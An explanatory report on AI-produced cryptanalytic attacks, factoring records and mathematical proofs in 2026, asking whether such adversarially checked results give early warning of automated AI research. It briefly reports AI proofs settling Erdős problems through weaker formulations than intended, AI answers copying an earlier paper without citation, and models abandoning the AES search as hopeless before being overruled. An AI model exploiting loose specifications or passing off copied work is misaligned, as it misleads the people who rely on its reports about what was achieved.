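# New results in cryptanalysis, mathematics and competitive security as early signs of automated AI research

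## What an adversarially checked result is and why it might give early warning

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers and other schemes that protect data. In 2026, AI systems produced new cryptanalytic attacks, proofs that settled open mathematical problems, and reports of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In all three fields, other people try hard to show that a claimed result is wrong, and machines often check it too. Some observers take these results as early evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research.

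Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI with little or no human labor. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. It uses "automation" more loosely, for AI carrying out any part of that sequence, so a company can have a good deal of automation by the paper's definition without having any under the stricter one. Early warning would be useful because, according to the paper, AI that improves AI could set off a feedback loop and produce dangerous capabilities sooner, before safeguards exist, though the paper calls the overall effect unclear.

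A leading indicator is a measurable sign that changes before the outcome it helps to predict. Building permits, for example, rise before housing construction does. The lead time is the interval between the two changes, and an indicator is not much use without some idea of its length.

People usually measure AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers or automatic scoring that let them compare models. Once the problems or their answers turn up in a model's training data (contamination), a high score may only reflect memory, and once models answer nearly everything correctly, scores have little room to rise. For example, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a large collection of machine-readable mathematical problems, reports that AI systems now routinely solve over 99% of MiniF2F, a set of high-school-level problems. Chan and colleagues add that real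 research has vaguer goals and messier feedback than a test. Rising scores can show that AI is getting closer to automating research without showing how far away it still is.

A novel result is a proof, attack or software flaw that was not publicly known before. A model cannot have memorized an answer that nobody has written down, which removes the worst form of contamination, though its training data may still include most of the ideas behind the answer. A novel result can also count toward a benchmark score. For example, 1,642 of the 7,559 statements in *Formal Conjectures* are open problems.

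In an adversarially checked field, capable people or machines have the means and the motive to refute a false claim. How well this protects against accepting false claims depends on how the checking works.

### Four checks and what each can miss

A cipher scrambles a message under a secret key, and the most damaging attack recovers that key. To test such an attack, pick a new key at random, keep it hidden and see whether the attack finds it. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers at the company that makes the Claude models describe doing this for an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices: the attack recovers a random key within a few hours. (Ciphers repeat one scrambling step, or round, many times. A reduced-round cipher is a deliberately weakened version with fewer repetitions, which cryptographers study to estimate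 the strength of the full one.)

Nobody bluffs their way past that test by guessing a long key. Some attacks claim less, though. They only tell two cases apart, and a coin toss gets that right half the time. For these, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, run 20 fresh games and require at least 17 wins. Pure guessing gets there with probability

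$$\frac{1140+190+20+1}{2^{20}} \approx 0.13\%.$$

That is small for one submission, but over a thousand submissions it comes to one or two false passes. So even here a reader needs the attempt count, meaning the number of problems or targets the system tried, including those it failed on.

The fresh-key check works only for attacks that are practical to run. Anthropic also reported an improved attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It builds on earlier work in which the attacker obtains $2^{105}$ encryptions of chosen messages, which is far beyond any computer, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was right. A successful attack may also exploit a mistake in the code that comes with a cipher rather than a flaw in its design. Fluri and colleagues found that most successful attacks on full-strength schemes exploited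 faulty code or loose specifications, and few exploited the design itself.

The nearest equivalent in mathematics is Lean, a language whose core program, the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. In 2026 a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old question about polynomial maps, passed this check against a statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures* when the counterexample was announced. Because the statement came first, nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

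Lean confirms that a proof fits the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem, and people get that match wrong fairly often. *Formal Conjectures* calls this mismatch misformalization and reports 291 cases that contributors have fixed. Some are simple mistakes. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes one in a problem left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where someone had typed the condition $m \neq 0$ instead of $n \neq 0$. In other cases the original problem is vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that when Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for that problem in January 2026, it was unclear at first whether the proof settled the version Erdős had meant.

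Even after a proof is found, accounts of what it established can differ. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports that Aristotle settled Erdős Problem 124 by exploiting a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the formal statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that the proof succeeded without using it. More AI review would not necessarily catch faulty formal statements. During *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize parts of statistical learning theory in Lean, three false target statements survived several rounds of the AI's own review before a person constructed counterexamples.

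The kernel can be wrong too. On 28 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one (*Lean 4.32.2*, Lean Language Reference, 2026). Ordinary proofs were probably at little risk, because only low-level programming that bypassed Lean's normal front end could reach the bug, and a fix went out an hour after the report (*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*). But *Validating a Lean Proof*, also in the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the "malicious" category, together with code that goes out of its way to trick the user.

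Review by hostile experts is older and much slower than either of these checks. In February 2026 OpenAI posted attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. It first believed its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, then concluded from outside commentary that it was not (OpenAI, *First Proof submissions*, 2026). Scientific American reported at the time that experts began questioning several credible-looking answers almost at once, and that proper vetting would take days.

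Experts also miss errors. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how mathematicians used Aristotle to turn a proof draft from ChatGPT into Lean. They noticed a gap in the draft only after the Lean version was complete. Aristotle had replaced the faulty step with one that worked, and they had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics to find out what had happened. Long proofs are even harder to check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that probably no human had yet read and understood OpenAI's 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Until someone qualified has checked a proof carefully, the absence of a refutation is only weak evidence that it is correct.

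Play against live opponents can check a result without a key or a proof. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol by four games to one, and Lee had every reason to look for its weak spots. The opponent's ability to adapt matters most. *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes how testers of the chess engine Stockfish play each development build 20,000 times against a frozen older version. This measures progress precisely, but it is closer to a benchmark because a frozen opponent can't adapt.

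A win against live opponents only shows how the players in that contest compare, and a weakness that none of them thought to attack stays hidden. A win also doesn't have to produce a new result. In capture-the-flag challenges, a common format for hacking contests, organizers plant the flaws that contestants look for, so at least one person already knew the answer.

### Three claims that can fail separately

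The case for early warning combines three claims: the results are hard to fake, they require the skills that AI research requires, and they arrive before automated AI research does. Any one of these could be false even if the other two are true.

These results are "hard to fake" only in a narrow sense, because all four checks test the result and none tests where it came from. A correct proof may not be new. A member of the First Proof team told Nature that several AI answers copied phrases line by line from an earlier paper without citing it. A result may also owe a lot to the human contribution, which covers the choice of problem, tools, prompts, ideas, checking and writing. METR quotes several announcements in which a generic prompt, sometimes from a person without training in the field, led to a discovery, but cautions that expertise may be hidden in the choice of problem, the training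 or the verification. Finally, no check on a single result can detect selective reporting, which means publishing successes and leaving out failures, because every published success may be genuine.

A system can produce an undisputed result without having the skills that AI research requires. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but was of no use for anything else. Cryptanalysis looks closer to AI research. In the AES work at Anthropic, the model proposed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and discarded several ideas before it found one that worked, much as a researcher would. But it had the exact goal of beating the best published attack, whereas Chan and colleagues describe AI research as having ambiguous objectives, longer time horizons and coordination across projects. The public record shows some sign of a gap between fields. METR found a sharp acceleration in reports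 of software flaws and a milder one in mathematics, but no clear acceleration in the efficiency of algorithms.

The first two claims are also in tension. A check that a computer can run thousands of times is a good training signal as well as a test. Developers can therefore train models specifically for checkable work, and the models may improve more at that work than at other tasks. METR mentions roughly this kind of training as one possible reason discoveries started to appear when they did.

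The claim about timing could be wrong in two ways. If AlphaGo's victory was the sign, the lead time is already more than ten years, which is too long to help anyone decide when to act. Or the lead time could be negative, with AI companies automating their own research before outsiders see anything unusual. METR considers it quite plausible that companies are making algorithmic discoveries at an increasing rate and keeping them private. It also quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 model, which describes measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. Outsiders could then see a model prove theorems but find little sign of it improving AI, even if it was doing so inside the company. It is also hard to date the automation of AI research because it happens gradually. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking it and think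 no single one is enough.

### Signs that people named in advance

It is easy to find apparent warnings after a surprising event, so it helps to know whether anyone named these signs beforehand. Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago many computer scientists thought it wildly implausible that AI could take over the world without warning. They expected that AI agents would first break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and that AI would solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Clay Millennium Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar prize on each. Aaronson sums up the attitude as "*That* will be the time to panic!" and says that even the most skeptical colleagues would have endorsed it.

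This is one person's memory, published in September 2026 within days of the news about Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Problem, and it may have become neater in the retelling. It is also about AI taking over the world, a larger matter than automated AI research. Still, the skeptics in the old argument clearly expected to have time to react after seeing the signs. Aaronson no longer seems to think so. The same post describes the Singularity, a runaway acceleration in AI, as having "already started", in which case the signs came at about the same time as the event.

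The record from 2025 is firmer because people wrote it down before the results arrived. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why models that had memorized nearly all human knowledge had not made one new connection that led to a discovery. That February, the Marginal Revolution blog post *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025) gave a fuller version of the question and passed on Patel's report that there had been no good answers. In April 2025, Patel raised it again in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* with Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had just published a forecast called AI 2027. Alexander replied that people cannot do this on demand either, and that discovery seems to come from good heuristics and luck. Kokotajlo asked, "Have you tried training the model to do the thing?"

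Patel, who has since changed position on how soon to expect very capable AI, was treating the absence of discoveries as evidence about the models. Anyone who accepted that reasoning in 2025 should also treat new discoveries as evidence. It is less clear how strong that evidence is, because the example in the podcast was medical. Somebody noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain in a similar way to a migraine, and tried magnesium supplements as a treatment. Testing an idea like that takes patients and months of waiting, and a fresh key or a proof checker doesn't help.

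## Reported attacks on ciphers and signature schemes

In cryptanalysis, a test can take hours instead of months if the attack is practical to run. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview, only one of which is practical to run. Anthropic estimates that each attack cost roughly $100,000 in model usage. Each took about a week to find, and the people supervising the model were not experts in the area.

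Researchers used machine learning to attack ciphers before 2026, but in a different way. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides from an August talk, distinguishes two kinds of work. In the older kind, researchers train a network on messages and their encryptions, then use it to recover a key, as in a 2019 attack on the cipher SPECK. In the newer kind, a language model studies the algorithm itself. This bears on AI research because it involves reading papers, proposing ideas and testing them.

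At least one specialist did not expect the July results. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on PostQuantum.com, concedes that its author was wrong to write in June 2025 that AI attacks "implementations and the people using them, never the math". The article still maintains that no network can learn a good cipher's key from its output.

### HAWK, an attack that runs

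HAWK is a digital signature scheme. A signer uses a secret key to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Whoever recovers the secret key can forge signatures. HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Some problems about lattices in hundreds of dimensions seem too hard for any computer, including a future quantum computer.

HAWK's designers entered it in a contest for new signature standards at NIST, the US standards agency. According to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), HAWK reached the third round on 14 May 2026 after 18 months of evaluation. It was the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates that advanced.

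The smallest version, HAWK-256, exists as a challenge for attackers. Anthropic's announcement gives the expected number of operations needed to recover a HAWK-256 key as $2^{64}$ before the attack and $2^{38}$ after it, a drop by a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out that this pair of numbers does not appear in the technical paper's table of computation estimates. The table in that paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* by Straznickas and Weis, covers one run of the most demanding step. The computation for that step falls from $2^{62}$ to $2^{38}$ on one measure, a factor of about 17 million, and from $2^{74}$ to $2^{52}$ on another, a factor of about 4 million.

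For the versions that people might actually have used, the paper gives the total cost of recovering a key:

| Version | Designers' estimate | Proven upper limit with the attack | Less rigorous estimate with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | $2^{150}$ | $2^{108}$ | about $2^{81}$ |
| HAWK-1024 | $2^{288}$ | $2^{182}$ | about $2^{147}$ |

The cryptographer JP Aumasson, who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, considers the attack impractical against everything except the test version. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026), he still calls it a meaningful break, because HAWK-512 aimed for 128 bits of security (about $2^{128}$ operations to break) and now has at most 108. Doubling the key size would restore the margin but remove much of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency.

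Straznickas and Weis tested the attack about as well as attacks in this field can be tested. They generated two HAWK-256 public keys with the official HAWK software and recovered a working secret key for each in a few hours on a single 96-core server. The same software then accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. Straznickas and Weis did not try the attack on HAWK-512, so the numbers in the table come from analysis.

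Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. They reviewed it and withdrew HAWK from the contest on 29 July, one day after the attack was published, The Hacker News (2026) reported. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page confirms the withdrawal. The withdrawal is stronger evidence that the attack works than an outsider's praise, because the designers had the most reason to look for a mistake and still gave up their own candidate. The Hacker News could not find an independent reproduction that day, though the PostQuantum.com article says the cryptographer Daniel Apon replied on NIST's mailing list within hours that the result was correct.

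The human contribution seems to have been mostly management. One Anthropic researcher, with a background in theoretical computer science but not in lattices, ran several copies of the model together for about 60 hours. The researcher suggested ways to keep track of ideas and named software libraries for checking calculations. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, a second found a way to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that it worked. In the paper, Straznickas and Weis describe their part as mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work".

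Human researchers had already done a lot of the groundwork, however. The attack exploits a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Van Gent and Pulles had proved in 2025 that such a symmetry would weaken the key, though they knew of none that an attacker could find. Pulles presented the work at a NIST conference that September (Pulles, *Hawk*, 2025). He is a member of the HAWK team, so the designers knew about the potential weakness. In its report on the second round, NIST had also asked for more analysis of this part of the design. The model therefore had published guidance on what to look for and where. It found the missing symmetry and worked out how to use it to recover a key.

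The published paper could easily have obscured some of this reliance on others' work. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for feedback on who deserved credit for parts of the attack, and say that AI-assisted work makes attribution harder. A reader who judges novelty only from an AI-written result may give the model too much credit, even if nobody intends to mislead.

Hengyi Luo posted a separate attack on HAWK to the NIST mailing list and credited it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, working with minimal human guidance. The preprint is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. The attack is weaker than Anthropic's and uses a different mathematical approach. The fact that two companies' models found attacks on HAWK in the same month makes luck a less likely explanation, but it also suggests that HAWK had become fairly easy to attack once the 2025 theorem was public.

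### AES, an attack on paper

The other July attack is on AES-128, the version of AES with a 128-bit key, reduced from 10 rounds to 7. Anthropic describes it as 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its type, from 2013. Both attacks require $2^{105}$ encryptions, too many for anyone to run, so their speeds are compared by counting operations on paper, and the size of the improvement depends on what one counts.

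The running time falls from $2^{99}$ to between $2^{89.3}$ and $2^{91.4}$, which matches Anthropic's figure. But cryptographers often judge an attack by its largest cost, whether that is time or data, and here the data requirement stays at $2^{105}$. As *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* explains, the technical paper acknowledges this and adds a version that trades time against data. Its largest cost is $2^{96.3}$, against $2^{99}$ in 2013:

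$$2^{99-96.3} = 2^{2.7} \approx 6.5.$$

Without one of the assumptions, the attack's complexity is $2^{96.9}$ and the improvement falls to a factor of about 4. A gain of four to six times is much less than 800, but it is still real progress on a target where the best attack had not improved for 13 years.

Anthropic published its researcher's messages to the model, and they contain no cryptography. The model's first runs ended with reports that AES was too well studied for anything easy to be left. The researcher replied that models tend to give up because they think the problem is impossible, and the model rewrote its setup to search for new ideas. The researcher then asked why it was not attacking 7 rounds, and sent three more substantive prompts over the next three days. In one, the researcher rejected the model's proposal to switch to a different cipher, and in another wrote that "we are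 not looking for low hanging fruit". The model found the main idea after three days and refined it over several more, writing about a billion tokens (word fragments) in total.

A person contributed to this result by deciding that the problem was worth more effort, which is an important part of research. The model kept concluding that the search was hopeless or that an easier target would do, and the person overruled it each time. But the person had no special knowledge to base this on. A simple program that always answered "keep going" might have done nearly as well, although it would also have kept going on the problems that really were hopeless.

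Checking took far longer than discovery. Two researchers spent several hundred hours on it over nearly a month, much of that time learning enough cryptography to follow the argument and then writing it up. An error in the AES attack, unlike one in the HAWK attack, could have gone unnoticed until somebody checked the line of the analysis that contained it.

Published human work has the same problem. Aumasson asked language models to look for errors in the security proofs of papers from EUROCRYPT 2026, a leading cryptography conference. The models found problems in most of the proofs, though the theorems may still be true. On the NIST mailing list, Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Apon asked for a community standard for judging such claims, fearing that they would otherwise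 overwhelm human reviewers.

Aumasson welcomed the AES result because new results on AES are rare, but suggested that the model's failure to find a stronger attack, or any attack on the full cipher, might matter more. Aumasson also expects language models never to break the established symmetric ciphers (where both parties share one key) and gives several reasons. Designers deliberately remove any pattern that would allow a simpler description of the cipher, which leaves little structure to exploit with a clever argument. Most known attacks track how a change in the input affects the output, an approach researchers have already explored thoroughly. Cryptanalysis also depends on experiments, since cryptanalysts often measure a statistical bias without understanding why it exists.

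The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Aumasson quotes, similarly calls symmetric ciphers "very messy" and "robust", and doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence will change that. Public-key schemes such as HAWK need mathematical structure to work, and attackers can reason about that structure. If Green and Aumasson are right, success against HAWK is weak evidence of what models can do against schemes that lack it.

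### LEA and other follow-up targets

The results on LEA, a symmetric cipher for small devices, complicate this picture because the improvement was very large. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages and $2^{86}$ units of work. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's attack needs fewer than $2^{30}$ encrypted messages, about a billion, and runs in under an hour on a modern desktop computer, although elsewhere in the same post it says that recovering a random key takes "a few hours".

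This doesn't refute Aumasson, whose prediction concerns full ciphers, because the attack is eleven rounds short of the full LEA. It does show that a large gain is possible without the kind of algebraic structure that HAWK had. One possible explanation is that LEA had been studied only lightly, so the size of the improvement may reflect how few people had tried more than the skill of whoever succeeded. AES has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher, while Anthropic argues that many ciphers in use have had too little. Anthropic announced the LEA attack as preliminary, since it still had to study how many messages the attack needs and why some keys are harder to recover. It gave no separate account of prompts or cost.

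Anthropic also announced a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent-128, where previously published attacks had needed more than $2^{70}$ message pairs. The gains on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 were below a factor of ten.

Other groups reported results in the same weeks. Saarinen set new records for recovering keys in McEliece, an encryption system that uses error-correcting codes instead of lattices, and described the work as AI-assisted. The method was a variant of an existing attack devised by people. While testing models on their benchmark, Fluri and colleagues saw two Claude models independently find the same previously unreported way to recover the key of SpoC, a full-strength encryption design from an earlier NIST contest.

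### The factoring records of September 2026

RSA is an older public-key system that still protects many online services. Each public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor that product can break the key. Researchers measure progress in factoring with a series of public challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020.

The factoring record was then broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). On 3 September Eric Lu of Cognition factored RSA-260 (260 decimal digits, 862 bits) using the company's coding agent Devin. On 19 September Stephen Weis, who co-wrote the HAWK paper, factored RSA-896, an 896-bit number, with Claude.

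Checking these results takes one multiplication. They contain little new mathematics, since the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and spread the work over idle machines. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026) likewise attributes the 896-bit record to coordinated computing capacity rather than a new algorithm. It also relays a November report in which Google DeepMind credits supervised AI agents with finding two weaknesses in RSA systems that use 1,024-bit keys.

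The records nevertheless matter more for working systems than either of the July attacks. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organizations with large numbers of graphics processors. For six years, the main obstacle to a new record may have been tedious engineering, which agents are good at.

### Rumors and the lattice papers of November 2026

In late November many people came to believe that an AI company had broken RSA itself. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a page that tracks the evidence, traces the story from speculation in October through anonymous posts in November to a post by Scott Aaronson on 25 November. According to Newsroom America, Aaronson was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had at least one "bombshell" relevant to code-breaking. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026)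 reported that Elon Musk said he had heard rumors too, and that the German Federal Office for Information Security announced it was examining claims about RSA-2048, the common 2,048-bit version.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers from unreleased Claude models, all about lattices rather than RSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. One paper gives a new quantum algorithm against the type of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older algorithm.

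These standards use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes encryption faster. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore the structure and treat such a lattice as if it were a generic one. The new algorithm exploits the structure. Two numbers describe the lattice: the degree $n$, which is the size of each structured component, and the rank $k$, which is the number of components. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers that had formed days earlier, gives the running time, leaving out smaller factors, as

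$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ stands for some polynomial in $k$. Write $c$ for that polynomial's value at a fixed rank and take logarithms to base 2. The cost is then $2^{c(\log_2 n)^2}$. When $n$ doubles from 256 to 512, the exponent rises from $64c$ to $81c$. For an attack whose cost is exponential in $n$, the exponent would double. The new algorithm therefore wins by a huge margin once $n$ is large enough, which is why cryptographers took it seriously.

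ML-KEM and ML-DSA never reach that point, because they hold $n$ at 256 and gain security by raising $k$, which makes $c$ larger. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the attack "galactic" and estimates that it would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against even the smallest versions. (In the simplified formula, that requires $c$ to be more than about 15.) The best earlier attacks already need an infeasible amount of computation, and this one needs vastly more. CIRG used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the computation required, so AI took part in the review as well as the discovery.

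Anthropic also reported that its models found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The other three papers strengthen the case for lattice cryptography, particularly the unstructured kind. Anthropic says the findings somewhat lower its long-term confidence in the two standards. CIRG recommends that organizations continue to adopt them at the highest security level they can support, and expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

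Anthropic released Lean versions of the proofs alongside the papers, and AI models compared the formal statements with the written ones. Much less is public about how the work was done. Neither CIRG's statement nor the reports by Otto and Martin give the number of prompts, the hours or the cost, all of which Anthropic had disclosed in July. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort each one received, which would in effect provide a count of attempts at cryptanalysis.

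CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that take ordinary computers slightly less than exponential time. It says the attacks use a result from a different company, OpenAI, which refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at around the same time. The hypothesis was a long-standing assumption about the minimum time computers need to solve certain logic problems.

The rumors were right that there was a breakthrough but wrong about what it was. Aaronson had written on 27 November that the breakthrough he knew about would not put any deployed system in imminent danger, but the RSA rumor continued. Expert judgment also changed quickly. The paper's title leaked first, after a cryptocurrency executive, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of it and someone used two AI models to guess the words. Based on the title and what was then known, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some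 of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". Once the paper was out, Aaronson added that the algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with a polynomial in the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that growth. Tsai (2026) reproduces the update in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*.

On 2 December, US agencies issued a joint statement about cryptographic findings that AI companies had brought forward. According to Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, the findings affect "some cryptography currently in use", but the agencies did not name the algorithms and saw no danger that was both immediate and widespread. The phrase could refer to the lattice papers, since ML-KEM is widely used, or to findings that no company has published, in which case the companies already know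 more than the public record shows.

### How much new research each case contains

A new idea can be valuable even if the attack built on it is useless in practice, so the size of a speedup is a poor way to rank these cases. A better criterion is what the AI system added that nobody had published.

By that standard, the quantum lattice algorithm ranks first. It applies to a whole family of problems that cryptographers had believed hard for quantum computers, and Ryan describes it as a new line of attack that researchers will now have to explore. How much the models contributed is harder to judge because the human contribution is still undisclosed.

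The attack on HAWK ranks second. The model found a mathematical object that specialists knew would be valuable but had not found themselves, though they had developed most of the surrounding methods. The attack is also the best documented case, with public code, a disclosed budget and a concession from the scheme's designers. It is a better choice than the lattice algorithm as a single example of a result that is both new and very hard to fake.

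The 7-round AES attack belongs below it. It adds one real idea, and some clever engineering to make that idea feasible, to a line of attacks that people had been improving for 18 years. Much of the rest of the result came from persistence. The LEA attack probably belongs near the AES attack, but it should rank lower if it applies standard techniques to a neglected cipher, and it could rank above the AES attack if it needed a new technique. Saarinen's McEliece records come lower because they extend a known attack and a human expert led the work.

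The RSA records come last because their contribution was engineering, but they are not the least relevant to automated AI research. Much of the work of improving AI is adapting existing code to new hardware, keeping many machines busy and fixing whatever breaks, which is what the factoring agents did. Their task was closer to routine work at an AI company than the lattice algorithm was, though the algorithm is better evidence that models can produce new ideas.

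## Reported solutions to open mathematical problems

Mathematicians had already solved many of the first "open" problems that AI helped to close. Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand questions, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists each one as open or solved. "Open" there may only mean that nobody involved with the site knows of a solution. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to have lasted so long and asked ChatGPT, which supplied a reference to an existing solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find overlooked solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

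By February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature. For example, Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper settled problem 1089. The total therefore overstates how many problems the tools helped solve with new mathematics.

People looking for new proofs made the same mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate working with his friend Liam Price, posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős problem 333. They believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a resolution in 1977. A Lean check would not have revealed this, because Lean verifies only that a proof is correct.

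Ten days later the pair had a solution to problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that the answer was unknown, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. Anthropic's researcher met similar resistance in the work on AES and overcame it by insisting.

In February the Scientific American article still described AI as "nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, but it was out of date about three months later.

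### From the unit distance problem to the ten results of August

In 1946 Erdős considered how many pairs of $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $c$ is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and most mathematicians agreed. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements that do better, using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem.

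Nine mathematicians checked this proof and wrote a companion paper on whether it was correct and why it mattered, with their own streamlined version. In the paper, Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended accepting the proof "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Jacob Tsimerman, who announced a move to OpenAI that July, called the construction "intimidating". People substantially improved the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, which held that any set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products.

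The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, was disproved that summer. It concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and return the same number of outputs, using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture held that if a certain determinant made from the map's derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had the company's Claude Fable model look for a disproof, and it found a counterexample. The Lean check described earlier was hardly needed, because anyone with the formulas and algebra software can compute the determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means that nothing can undo the map.

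On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, each result settles a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How densely can equal balls fill high-dimensional space? | Lower ceilings on the density |
| How many strings of bits can all differ from each other in at least a set number of places? | Exponentially better bounds |
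| Can finite permutations approximate every infinite group (a collection of symmetries)? | No: some groups are "non-sofic" |
| Does an algebra built from certain groups always determine the group? (Connes's rigidity conjecture) | No |
| How many additions and multiplications does the permanent, a cousin of the determinant, require? | Higher minimums |
| If two players must win many copies of a quantum game at once, do their chances shrink exponentially? | Yes |
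| How hard is it to find, even roughly, the lattice point closest to a given point? | Hard even with a generous margin of error |
| How large can a convex body be if its center of mass is the only grid point inside it? | The exact maximum in every dimension |
| With $k$ colors for the links between points, how many points can a network have before a one-colored triangle must appear? | The number grows faster than exponentially in $k$ |
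| How many links can a network have while avoiding given patterns? | Answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

*OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the first of the ten was the first improvement to a major packing limit since 1978. OpenAI released a 249-page manuscript and a Lean file for each result. According to Quartz (2026), the files contain no uses of "sorry", which marks an unproved step in Lean.

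OpenAI's page gives roughly $2,000 as the cost of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", so the figure covers all ten problems, or about $200 each. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's page, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took the company to be claiming less than $2,000 per problem. OpenAI priced the tokens at the rates for a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and left out the writing, the Lean work and every failed attempt. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems without success.

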